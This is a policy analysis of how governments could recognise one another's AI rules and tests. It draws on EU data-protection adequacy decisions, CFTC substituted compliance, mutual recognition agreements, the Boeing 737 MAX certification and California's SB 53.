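A student in Abu Dhabi and a student in Lyon might ask the same question about hereditary rule and get different answers, without either knowing what the other had read. If every government could order its own version, people in different countries who disagree would also have fewer facts in common. A developer that adds safeguards only where the law requires them would also give the weakest protection to people whose governments have not acted, many of whom live in poorer countries.

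Supporters of country-specific versions argue that people are entitled to make their own laws. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States protects it as free speech, and both positions have long had democratic support. A chatbot that follows each country's law respects both choices. A single worldwide version would still be political, because someone in San Francisco or Brussels would have to choose its rules.

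This is a good reply for Germany, but a much weaker one for a country whose people cannot vote out the ruler they are forbidden to criticise. Even in a democracy, voters can reconsider a restriction only if they know it exists, so a law that bans the chatbot's notice is harder to defend than one that bans only the content.

A state's right to govern itself also does not entitle it to a version with weaker safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon, because an epidemic would not stay within that state's borders, and neither would an attack using stolen weights.

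## Declaring another country's rules good enough

A developer that offers separate versions of a model must still comply with the rules of every country whose market it enters. A government can remove some of this work by deciding that another country's rules protect people about as well as its own and letting companies rely on those rules. This finding is called an adequacy decision in EU data protection law and equivalence in EU financial regulation. American financial regulators call the resulting arrangement substituted compliance. The government makes the finding on its own, so it can also withdraw it.

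### How the EU judges another country's data protection law

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU because a company could otherwise avoid the law by sending its files abroad. Its *Article 45 Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision* allows the European Commission to lift the restriction for a country, territory, sector or international organisation.

The Commission examines the country's laws, its data protection regulator and its international commitments. Besides privacy statutes, it must consider the country's respect for human rights, police and intelligence access to personal data, and whether Europeans can enforce their rights there. The regulator must be independent and effective in practice. Saluste (2021) points out in *Adequacy decisions* that the list is open-ended, so the Commission may weigh other factors too.

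The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the country may achieve this by different means. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran says in IAPP's *European Commission upholds 11 adequacy decisions* that a foreign law does not have to be a carbon copy of the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* lists four steps for adopting a decision. The Commission first proposes it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, then gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. The European Parliament and the Council may ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision that exceeds the Commission's powers, but cannot force it to.

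The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. According to Saluste, the Board wanted changes to Japan's rules in 2018, and the Commission went ahead without them. The Board's predecessor found Monaco's law adequate in 2012, but the Commission never adopted a decision and never said why. Saluste also reports that the Commission does not publish the academic studies it commissions for these assessments, and that Ireland once delayed the decision on Israel for political reasons.

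After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission has to monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. It can repeal a decision only after giving the country notice and a full statement of reasons, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*. Older decisions went much longer without a check. In January 2024, the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* covered eleven adopted under the GDPR's predecessor, some dating from 2000 and 2001. The review left all eleven in place, although one commentator told IAPP that considerable gaps remained between Israel's law and the GDPR.

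The decision on the United Kingdom differs because the Commission adopted it in 2021 with an expiry date. The Commission therefore had to review British law again before renewing the decision in December 2025.

Only the Court of Justice can declare a decision invalid. It has struck down three, all about the United States. The Commission appears never to have withdrawn one on its own initiative because a country's protection had become too weak.

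### Seventeen decisions in a quarter of a century

By late 2026, sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation had an adequacy decision. An earlier European Commission list named fifteen, and the European Patent Organisation joined them in July 2025 and Brazil in January 2026. Some decisions cover only part of a country. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, and the American one covers only companies that have joined a special scheme.

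How long an adequacy decision takes depends on whether one counts the talks before the formal procedure. Brazil's formal procedure ran from 5 September 2025 to 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*, but the two sides had done most of the work before it began. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes the decision as part of a broader trade partnership with Latin American countries. Kenya began its talks in May 2024, and CADE's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments* reports that the Commission was still working on its assessment two years later. The Commission named Japan and South Korea as priorities in January 2017. Japan got its decision after two years and South Korea after almost five.

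Developers now release new frontier models every few months, so a decision on another country's AI rules that took this long would compare rules written for models no longer on sale.

### Contracts and company rules as a fallback

Companies in other countries can still receive European data, but they have to provide the protection themselves. Most use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written for the sender and the recipient to put in their contract. A multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules, a privacy code that covers transfers within the group and must be approved by a European data protection authority. There are also exceptions for particular transfers, such as those made to book a hotel abroad.

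Saluste illustrates the difference with an imaginary company that collects data from about 500 others. If its country has no adequacy decision, the company must update all 500 contracts when EU law changes. A competitor in a country with a decision has nothing to renegotiate.

The clauses do not fully replace a decision, because a contract between two companies does not bind the recipient's government. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that exporters must check whether the destination's law lets the recipient keep its promises. If it doesn't, they must add safeguards such as encryption, and stop the transfer if no safeguard works. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States under the clauses.

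### The American decisions that the Court struck down

The first of the three annulled decisions covered airline passenger records and was struck down in 2006. The other two covered commercial data generally and show how such a system breaks down and how governments repair it.

The Safe Harbour decision of 2000 let American companies certify that they followed a set of privacy principles, and the FTC could punish certified companies that violated them. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from internet companies, and Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data where those agencies could get it. The regulator refused to investigate, because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

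In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice held that national regulators must examine such complaints, and it annulled the Safe Harbour decision. Under Safe Harbour, American security demands took priority over the privacy principles with no clear limit, and Europeans had no legal remedy. Nine months later, the Commission and the United States replaced it with the Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance.

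The Court also annulled the Privacy Shield, in *Schrems II* (2020). It held that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent of the government and could not bind the intelligence agencies. The Court allowed no transition period, so more than 5,000 companies lost their legal basis for transfers that day.

The next replacement took three years. In October 2022, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Justice Department whose rulings bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission then adopted a decision on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

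The annulments changed American practice, since the government would probably not have created a surveillance tribunal for Europeans without them. But Congress did not pass a law, so a president can undo most of the change with another executive order.

### Latombe's appeal and the dismissal of an FTC commissioner

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that because Latombe sued directly instead of going through a national court, he had to show both that the decision was unlawful and that it affected him personally. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It accepted the safeguards for the review court's independence and held that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval as long as a court can review the collection afterwards.

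Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) says the outcome could significantly affect companies that rely on the decision. In the four grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he mostly challenges those two findings. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent, that an executive order cannot establish a proper tribunal, and that bulk collection needs prior approval. He also objects that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

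On 29 June 2026, while the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. In a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), EDPB chair Talus reminded the Commission that its decision had expressly relied on the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess the ruling's effect. According to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the decision relies on the FTC 259 times. Schrems, noyb's founder, called on the Commission to withdraw the decision.

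Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs the American side, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints reached the agency, because the company, an independent complaints body and an arbitrator deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect other ways of transferring data. On surveillance, Propp and Swire (2026) argue in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* that the review court survives the ruling. The judges' protection never came from the kind of statute the Supreme Court struck down, though this means a president could always have removed it.

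Greenstein's argument is about results, but Article 45 also makes the regulator's independence a criterion. The Court of Justice has enforced such independence inside the EU, holding in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. Schrems seems to have the better argument on independence, although noyb's statement that the whole structure has collapsed goes too far. The decision remains valid until the Commission repeals it or the Court annuls it, and more than 3,700 organisations were using it in November.

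Latombe's appeal may not settle the matter. The National Law Review notes that the General Court appears to have judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it may take a new case to address the ruling on the FTC. Schrems's lawyers were drafting such a case in August.

### Comparing financial rules one at a time

Data protection decisions approve a whole system, so losing one part can endanger everything that depends on it. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, found a way to limit this risk.

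After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Foreign banks that traded enough swaps with Americans had to register with the CFTC, and many then faced two sets of rules on the same subjects. In December 2013 the CFTC compared its own requirements with those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It judged subjects such as risk management and record-keeping separately, and accepted a foreign rule in place of its own only where it found the two comparable.

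Under a 2020 rule, when the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) decides whether to accept a foreign rule in place of its own, it considers what the foreign rule covers and is meant to achieve, whether it produces a comparable outcome despite differences in wording, and whether the foreign authority can supervise and enforce it. The CFTC can also add conditions. In 2024 it accepted EU capital rules for certain French and German swap dealers, but required those dealers to hold at least $20 million of the highest-quality capital and to send it copies of their financial reports. If a dealer breaks the foreign rule, the CFTC can punish it for breaking the corresponding American one.

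Judging a country's rules one at a time takes more work than judging them as a whole, and a company has to keep track of which foreign rules count. But if the country weakens one rule, the CFTC can withdraw its finding on that rule and leave the others in place.

### The Swiss stock exchange

EU law used to require investment firms to trade most shares on EU exchanges or on foreign exchanges the Commission found equivalent. In December 2017, the Commission gave American, Australian and Hong Kong exchanges equivalence with no time limit. It gave Swiss exchanges one year, and linked any extension to progress on a general treaty between Switzerland and the EU. The treaty covered matters such as dispute settlement and the free movement of workers, and had little to do with how the Zurich exchange supervised trading.

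The Commission extended the deadline by six months and then let equivalence lapse on 30 June 2019, although Swiss exchange rules had not become weaker. Switzerland retaliated by forbidding EU exchanges to trade Swiss shares, so the EU rule no longer applied to those shares and European firms could keep trading them in Zurich. The Swiss exchange kept its business, and Switzerland left the treaty talks in 2021.

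Switzerland escaped this pressure only because of a feature of the EU rule that few other industries could exploit. Expiry dates made the Commission reassess British data protection law, but they also let it end Swiss equivalence without finding fault with Swiss exchanges.

### What a decision on AI rules would judge

The AI Act gives the Commission no power to declare another country's rules for general-purpose models equivalent, so EU legislators would have to create that power. They would also have to decide whether the Commission should judge a whole legal regime, a regulator or a single duty.

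A decision on a whole regime would save developers the most work, but few countries would qualify, because AI laws differ so much in what they cover. California's frontier law has no rule on copyright, for example, and South Korea's does not require developers to publish their risk assessments. For a decision on a regulator, the Commission would assess whether a foreign authority has the staff, skill and legal powers to test models. This suits testing, because the results depend heavily on who does it, but a skilled authority may still be enforcing a weak rule. A decision on a single duty, like the CFTC's, mostly avoids both problems. The Commission should still ask who enforces the duty, because reports are of little use unless someone competent reads them.

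The standard would be harder to set than in data protection. When the Court of Justice required essentially equivalent protection, European authorities had twenty years of experience with their own rules. The AI Act's testing duties are new and broadly worded. If the Commission compared only the wording of two laws, it could approve a country whose developers run a few token tests.

The Commission also could not simply copy the data protection criteria. The AI Office is one of its own departments, so it would be odd for the Commission to insist that a foreign AI regulator be independent of the government.

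Withdrawing recognition needs more care for AI models than for data. When an adequacy decision ends, a company can at least stop sending files. Suppose the Commission accepts another country's safety assessments in 2028 and withdraws its acceptance in 2030, when a developer has five models on sale in Europe. The developer can test them again, but it is too late to do the EU's tests before release. A sensible decision would apply EU rules to new models at once and give existing models a fixed grace period, perhaps a year, to meet them. It would make an exception to the grace period if the foreign tests had missed something dangerous.

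Developers would also need a fallback that did not depend on whether their country's rules had been declared good enough. The Code of Practice could serve this purpose, as standard clauses do for data, because a developer from any country can sign it and show compliance directly.

The law could make another Swiss case less likely by limiting the grounds for withdrawal to safety and letting developers challenge the reasons in court. It should also set out what happens if the Commission lets a decision expire.

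### California's clause on federal incident reports

California's SB 53 already contains a small version of this method. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

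A designation applies to a developer only after the developer declares to the office that it intends to comply through the federal rule. It then counts as complying with California's section on incident reports to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law, and the attorney general can seek the usual penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can revoke its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

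This resembles the CFTC's method, since California would accept one duty but keep its power to punish. Because the clause covers guidance documents, California could make voluntary federal advice enforceable against developers that chose to follow it.

The clause covers only the section on incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework and its report on each new model. It also covers only federal rules, so California could not use it to accept a report made to the EU's AI Office or to New York. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) calls the clause a new form of "cooperative AI federalism" and describes it as a way for federal rules to satisfy state requirements, which makes it sound broader than it is.

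The office does not appear to have designated any federal document by early December 2026. It has had little to choose from, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law. If California did accept a federal rule, a developer would still owe New York a separate report unless New York accepted the rule too.

### A European decision on SB 53

If the Commission had the power to recognise foreign AI rules, a developer could ask it to accept California's SB 53. The table compares the EU's main duties for the most capable models with the closest duties in that statute.

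| EU duty | Closest duty in SB 53 | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and downstream companies | Public report on matters such as languages, types of output and intended uses | Not equivalent |
| Copyright policy | None | Not equivalent |
| Summary of training data | None, though another California law requires documentation of training data | Possible, if the decision includes the other law |
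| Evaluation with adversarial testing | Assessment of dangerous capabilities by methods the developer chooses | Equivalent only with conditions |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | The same for catastrophic risks | Equivalent for part of the EU's list |
| Security of the model and its infrastructure | Published practices for protecting unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | Equivalent only with conditions |
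| Reports of serious incidents | Reports of fewer kinds of incident, to a state office | Not equivalent without a wider definition and a copy for the AI Office |

The first two findings are easy because a list of supported languages does not tell a downstream company how the model works, and SB 53 leaves copyright to other laws. The result in the training data row depends on which laws the Commission judges. California would fail on SB 53 alone, but the Commission could count the other statute if it judged California law as a whole.

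For evaluation, a developer that uses adversarial testing could satisfy both laws with the same tests, but SB 53 holds developers only to their own frameworks, which may promise very little. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by outside assessors, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators left them out of SB 53. The Commission could fill the gap with a condition, as the CFTC did with capital. It might accept a Californian assessment only if the developer's framework required adversarial testing.

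The Commission could accept the Californian assessment for the systemic risks that both laws cover and require a separate one for those that only the EU lists, such as large-scale manipulation.

Incident reports under SB 53 would not qualify as equivalent, partly because the law does not list foreign regulators among the bodies that can receive them. It allows the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. If the Commission accepted these reports without requiring a copy, the AI Office might never hear about an accident that had killed Europeans.

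The decision would also need to limit which developers could use it. A developer below California's revenue or computation threshold would have no Californian assessment for the Commission to accept, even if the EU's rules covered its model.

California's enforcement is also weaker than the EU's. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 600 violations to reach that amount. Its attorney general also has to go to court for each penalty, and SB 53 doesn't empower any authority to examine the model itself.

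Finally, the recognised law could stop applying. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and both federal proposals described earlier would displace state AI laws. If either were enacted, the Commission would have recognised duties that nobody could enforce, much as it relied on a protection for FTC commissioners that no longer exists.

A decision with this many conditions would save a developer less work than it might hope. The Commission has little reason to accept a Californian duty that is weaker than the European one, and a developer that meets a duty at least as strict has already done most of what the European one requires. Recognition helps most where two laws achieve the same result in different ways, or require the same facts on different forms. For SB 53, the main gain might be that a developer could file a single risk assessment in both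 places without worrying that the AI Office would object to its format.

Recognition could also resolve a direct conflict, because a government that accepts another country's rule stops enforcing its own. But governments grant recognition when they share a purpose, and the worst conflicts arise when their purposes differ. The EU is unlikely to find that Chinese limits on political speech protect EU citizens as well as European law does, and China is just as unlikely to accept European rules as a substitute for those limits.

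### Certifying whole countries

An international body could apply one standard to every country, so that no single trading partner decided who passed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Governments would regulate their own developers as they preferred, and the organisation would check whether each government's system met minimum international standards.

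Trade limits would give governments a reason to take part. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips to those jurisdictions.

The proposal draws on existing bodies in aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering. Aviation has the most encouraging record. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in September 2023. This penalized airlines for their government's failings, which was unfair to the careful ones but gave all of them a reason to press for reform.

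The import ban would be hard to enforce for AI. Aircraft can be identified by their registration numbers, but inspecting a product usually would not reveal whether its designer had used an uncertified chatbot. Customs officers could check for models built into cars or medical devices, but they could not check whether every company had used one in its work, especially if the company had downloaded the weights. A narrower ban on selling AI services from uncertified jurisdictions would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on governments.

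Large countries might be able to ignore the system. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying companies' real owners, but did not put it on either of its public lists, which mostly name much smaller economies. An AI body would be tempted to be as lenient with the United States and China, which train most frontier models and could do the most damage to members that banned their products. Poor countries with no frontier developers might have to build a regulator just to keep exporting.

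The bans would also need a defence in trade law, since World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to treat similar goods differently because of where they come from. The rules contain exceptions for protecting human life and for national security, which members could use more easily to defend a ban on dangerous models than a ban on every product made using them. The proposal leaves out military AI because governments would be unlikely to accept inspection of it.

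Under a working certification system, the EU would know that California supervises its developers properly, but the AI Office could still demand its own tests and documents. To remove that duplication, governments would also have to promise to accept one another's results.

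## Accepting another country's approvals and tests

Governments already accept one another's checks on toasters, pesticides and aircraft. Unlike an adequacy decision, which one government makes alone, mutual recognition usually binds both sides. They may agree to accept a finished product, a certificate, test data, or the competence of the tester. How much control the importing country keeps depends greatly on which of these it accepts.

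| What the importing country accepts | Who checks, and by whose rules | Who can still refuse | What trust rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product (EU single market) | The home country, by its own rules | The importing country, if it can justify the refusal | A shared treaty and a common court |
| The certificate (EU–US agreement of 1998) | An assessor in the exporting country, by the importing country's rules | The importing country's regulator, which can recall the product or challenge the assessor | The exporting government's supervision of its assessors |
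| The test data (OECD system for chemicals) | A laboratory, by agreed test methods | Each country, when it decides what the data mean | Government inspections of laboratories |
| The tester's competence (ILAC and IAF) | An accreditation body, by international standards | Any regulator, unless its own law requires acceptance | Accreditation bodies' reviews of one another |

Only the first kind frees a company from the importing country's rules, so only it can remove a direct conflict. The other three reduce the cumulative burden by letting the company avoid repeating tests.

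### A French liqueur in Germany

In 1976 the importer Rewe-Zentral asked to sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15–20% alcohol, in Germany, where the law required at least 32%. In *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a company may normally sell a product anywhere in the Community once it is lawfully on sale in one member state. Another member state may refuse the product only if its rule is necessary for a purpose such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision.

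Germany argued that weak spirits build tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court answered that German shops already sold plenty of weak drinks, and that people usually diluted the strong ones. Germany also wanted to stop producers from gaining an unfair advantage by using less alcohol, which was the most expensive ingredient because of the tax on it. The Court thought a label showing the drink's strength and origin would be enough.

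The German government objected more broadly that if French liqueur could enter at French strength, French law would in effect set the minimum for Germany. Any member state that relaxed a rule could legislate for the whole Community without the others' consent or even their knowledge. The exceptions for health and consumer protection partly address this objection. The EU has also replaced national rules with common ones for many of the riskier products, including toys and medical devices, so the *Cassis* principle now applies mainly to other products. Under a 2019 regulation, an authority that wants to keep one of these out must assess it and give the company reasons.

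Governments outside the EU would find this hard to copy for AI. If the principle applied between California and the EU, a developer could sell Europeans any model that was lawful in California unless the EU could show that its extra rules were necessary. California and the EU have no common court to judge whether they were. China and the EU also have no common court to decide whether China's limits on political answers are necessary.

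### Certificates under the EU–US agreement

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) avoids this problem because each side keeps its own rules and, under Article 4, does not have to accept the other's standards. A laboratory on either side can test a radio against the other side's requirements. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need a second laboratory abroad, but it may still have to build two versions of the radio.

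Each government proposes its own assessors, and the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose them. It needs documented evidence to contest an assessor's competence. If one side later loses confidence in an assessor, the two governments discuss it in committee, normally for no more than 20 days. If they cannot agree, the side that complained can have the assessor suspended. Earlier results from that assessor remain valid unless a regulator rejects them for reasons such as safety. Regulators can still ban or recall any product they consider dangerous, but they must tell the other side why within 15 days.

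The agreement had six annexes for different sectors, and their record is mixed.

| Annex | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Came into operation |
| Recreational craft | Seems to have come into operation, with little use |
| Electrical safety | The EU suspended it in the early 2000s |
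| Medical devices | Never fully came into operation |
| Inspections of drug factories | Stalled until a new version took effect in 2017 |

Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility were the easiest sectors. A laboratory can measure a device's radio emissions, and American regulators already relied on private laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still supports both annexes.

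In electrical safety, the EU and US systems were too different for mutual recognition to benefit both sides equally. As Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* explains, European manufacturers declare that their own products are safe, and authorities check them after they go on sale. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires employers to use equipment that an approved laboratory has tested. American exporters therefore had little need for a certificate in Europe, while European exporters needed one in America. OSHA also wanted to approve European laboratories itself, so the annex had little effect. The EU later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations instead, and OSHA declined in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, has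 since proposed a new agreement on machinery and counted 37 product categories for which OSHA still requires an approved laboratory's mark.

For medical devices, the annex covered reports on factories' quality systems and on devices awaiting approval, according to the Federal Register (1998). American officials had to gain confidence in Europe's private assessors before relying on them. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reports that the two sides missed the deadline for the formal list of assessors. Companies still face double controls, according to Medtech Insight's *EU And US Could Do More Together In Areas Of Medtech Approvals*.

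Under the drug annex, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to assess the inspectors of every EU country. It finished doing so for human medicines in July 2019, more than 20 years after the governments signed the agreement. Both sides now normally rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so the effort was probably worthwhile.

Recognition is easier if the rules already match. The UK government (2024) published an agreement with the United States that accepts certificates for marine equipment because the two countries' regulations are equivalent. Both follow international conventions on safety at sea. No comparable treaty sets common requirements for frontier models.

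### Chemical data and accredited laboratories

Chemical regulators in many countries accept one another's safety tests but make their own decisions. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory used an OECD test method and followed Good Laboratory Practice. Some other countries, including India and Brazil, have joined the arrangement. A Canadian regulator must accept an Indian study of how a pesticide affects rats if the study meets these conditions, but it can still ban the pesticide. The EU stopped approving the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, for example, but American farmers still use it.

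Good Laboratory Practice grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for many companies, had invented some of its results. The rules now require laboratories to keep enough records for an inspector to reconstruct a study. Governments inspect the laboratories and also review one another's inspection programmes.

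The OECD estimated in 2019 that its work on chemicals, including this system, saved governments and companies about €309 million a year. An estimate from 2010 was about half that. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on assumptions about how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated. The system also spares many laboratory animals.

Accreditation covers far more kinds of test but creates weaker duties. An accreditation body visits a laboratory and checks its staff, equipment and methods, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies review one another under arrangements run by two international associations, ILAC for laboratories and inspectors, and IAF for organisations that certify products or management systems. The two associations planned to merge in 2026.

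These arrangements do not bind governments, but a regulator can choose to rely on them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires laboratories that test children's products to be accredited by an ILAC signatory. It also keeps its own list of accepted laboratories and can remove laboratories from it. An accredited laboratory should perform a test properly, but accreditation does not show that the test is the right one for the risk.

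The effects on trade are harder to measure than the savings on tests. The economists Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo found in 2008 that mutual recognition agreements increased trade between the countries that signed them. The agreements generally didn't harm outsiders unless they limited recognition to products made in the signatory countries, in which case some of the members' additional trade with one another replaced trade with outsiders. Estimates of the effect vary by industry. Countries also tend to sign such agreements with partners they already trust and trade with, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the agreements caused.

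### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely heavily on one another, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which this went wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, accepted it the same month. Under an EU-US agreement, EASA concentrated on selected features instead of repeating the whole American assessment. The FAA had delegated much of its own work to Boeing employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and an international review later found that the FAA had not fully understood the system. European passengers were therefore relying on the FAA's assessment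 and, through it, on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

Other authorities had kept the right to refuse, and used it. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the design itself and ran its own test flights. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did, and added conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them. EASA also said it would examine the critical parts of new American aircraft more closely, including those of the Boeing 777X. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over work it delegates to manufacturers.

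The two sides kept their aviation agreement. Repeating every test of every aircraft would be expensive, and air travel had become much safer while regulators relied on one another. But a second review of the riskiest parts can catch flaws that the first one missed. Suppose each of two regulators has an 80% chance of noticing a flaw. If they review the aircraft independently, there is a 4% chance that both miss it. If the second accepts the first one's approval, the chance that the flaw is missed rises to 20%.

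A similar chain of trust could easily form in AI. California's SB 53 relies on a developer's own risk assessment, so a foreign regulator that accepted the result would be trusting the company. A regulator that accepts foreign results therefore needs enough skilled staff to notice when a result looks wrong, or its right to refuse will be of little use.

### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages governments to use common standards and accept one another's checks. Three of its provisions matter here:

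- Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.
- Article 2.7 requires them to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's different regulations as equivalent, if these adequately achieve the same aims.
- Article 6.1 requires them to accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. They may first ask for evidence that the tester is competent, such as accreditation.

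Peru used Article 2.4 to win a case against the EU in 2002. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard let sellers use names such as "Pacific sardines" for others. Articles 2.7 and 6.1 are much weaker because a government can refuse a foreign rule or test if it is not satisfied with it.

How far any of this applies to AI is uncertain. The agreement covers goods, including an AI system built into a medical device. A chatbot that runs on a server in Ohio and answers a user in Paris looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services lets governments recognise one another's standards but puts much less pressure on them to do so. WTO members have also never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service, so it is unclear which agreement covers open-weight models.

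The EU, at least, treats the agreement on goods as relevant to assessing AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 127* reproduces a paragraph from the AI Act's preamble that cites that agreement and calls for the Commission to pursue recognition agreements with other countries.

### Foreign assessors under the AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act provides the legal basis for such agreements (European Commission, *Article 39*). It allows a foreign assessor to do the work of a notified body (an organisation that EU law authorises to assess products) if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country and the assessor either meets the same requirements as European assessors or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

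Suppose a Japanese company makes a face-recognition system for European football stadiums. If the EU and Japan had an agreement covering such systems, an assessor in Tokyo could check it against the AI Act, and the company would not have to hire a European assessor. The system would still have to meet European rules, as a radio sold in Europe does under the EU–US agreement.

But few AI systems need an outside assessor. DATUREX's *Recital 125*, another paragraph from the act's preamble, explains that legislators limited outside assessment at first because product certifiers had little experience with the different risks of AI. Most outside assessments will concern AI in products that already need them, such as medical devices. A separate list covers sensitive uses, including hiring and policing. The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council note that only the biometric systems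 on this list currently come under notified bodies. Developers of the others assess their own systems.

The same amendments also make the Commission responsible for assessing a system before it goes on sale if the system needs an outside assessment and the AI Office supervises it. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A foreign assessor may therefore have no role if, for example, OpenAI builds a biometric system on one of its own models.

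Article 39 does not apply to general-purpose models themselves. It is in the act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the act does not require a notified body to approve a general-purpose model. The EU would need a different legal provision to make the AI Office accept a foreign evaluation. Without one, the Office can still read the foreign results and decide how much weight to give them.

### What an ISO certificate shows

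International standards could give governments a common basis for recognising each other's approvals and tests. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report that connects AI assessment with the existing standards for laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and accreditation bodies. These standards describe how to run a competent testing organisation but do not set a safe level of risk for a model.

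The best-known AI standard for companies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. An auditor can certify a company against it, and Anthropic was certified in January 2025. The certificate shows that the company has a management process and was following it at the time of the audit, but not whether its newest model would help someone attack a power station.

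An ISO certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. A high-risk system is presumed to comply if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. European standards bodies could adopt ISO texts where they fit, which would help foreign companies, but they may need to add requirements on matters such as fundamental rights.

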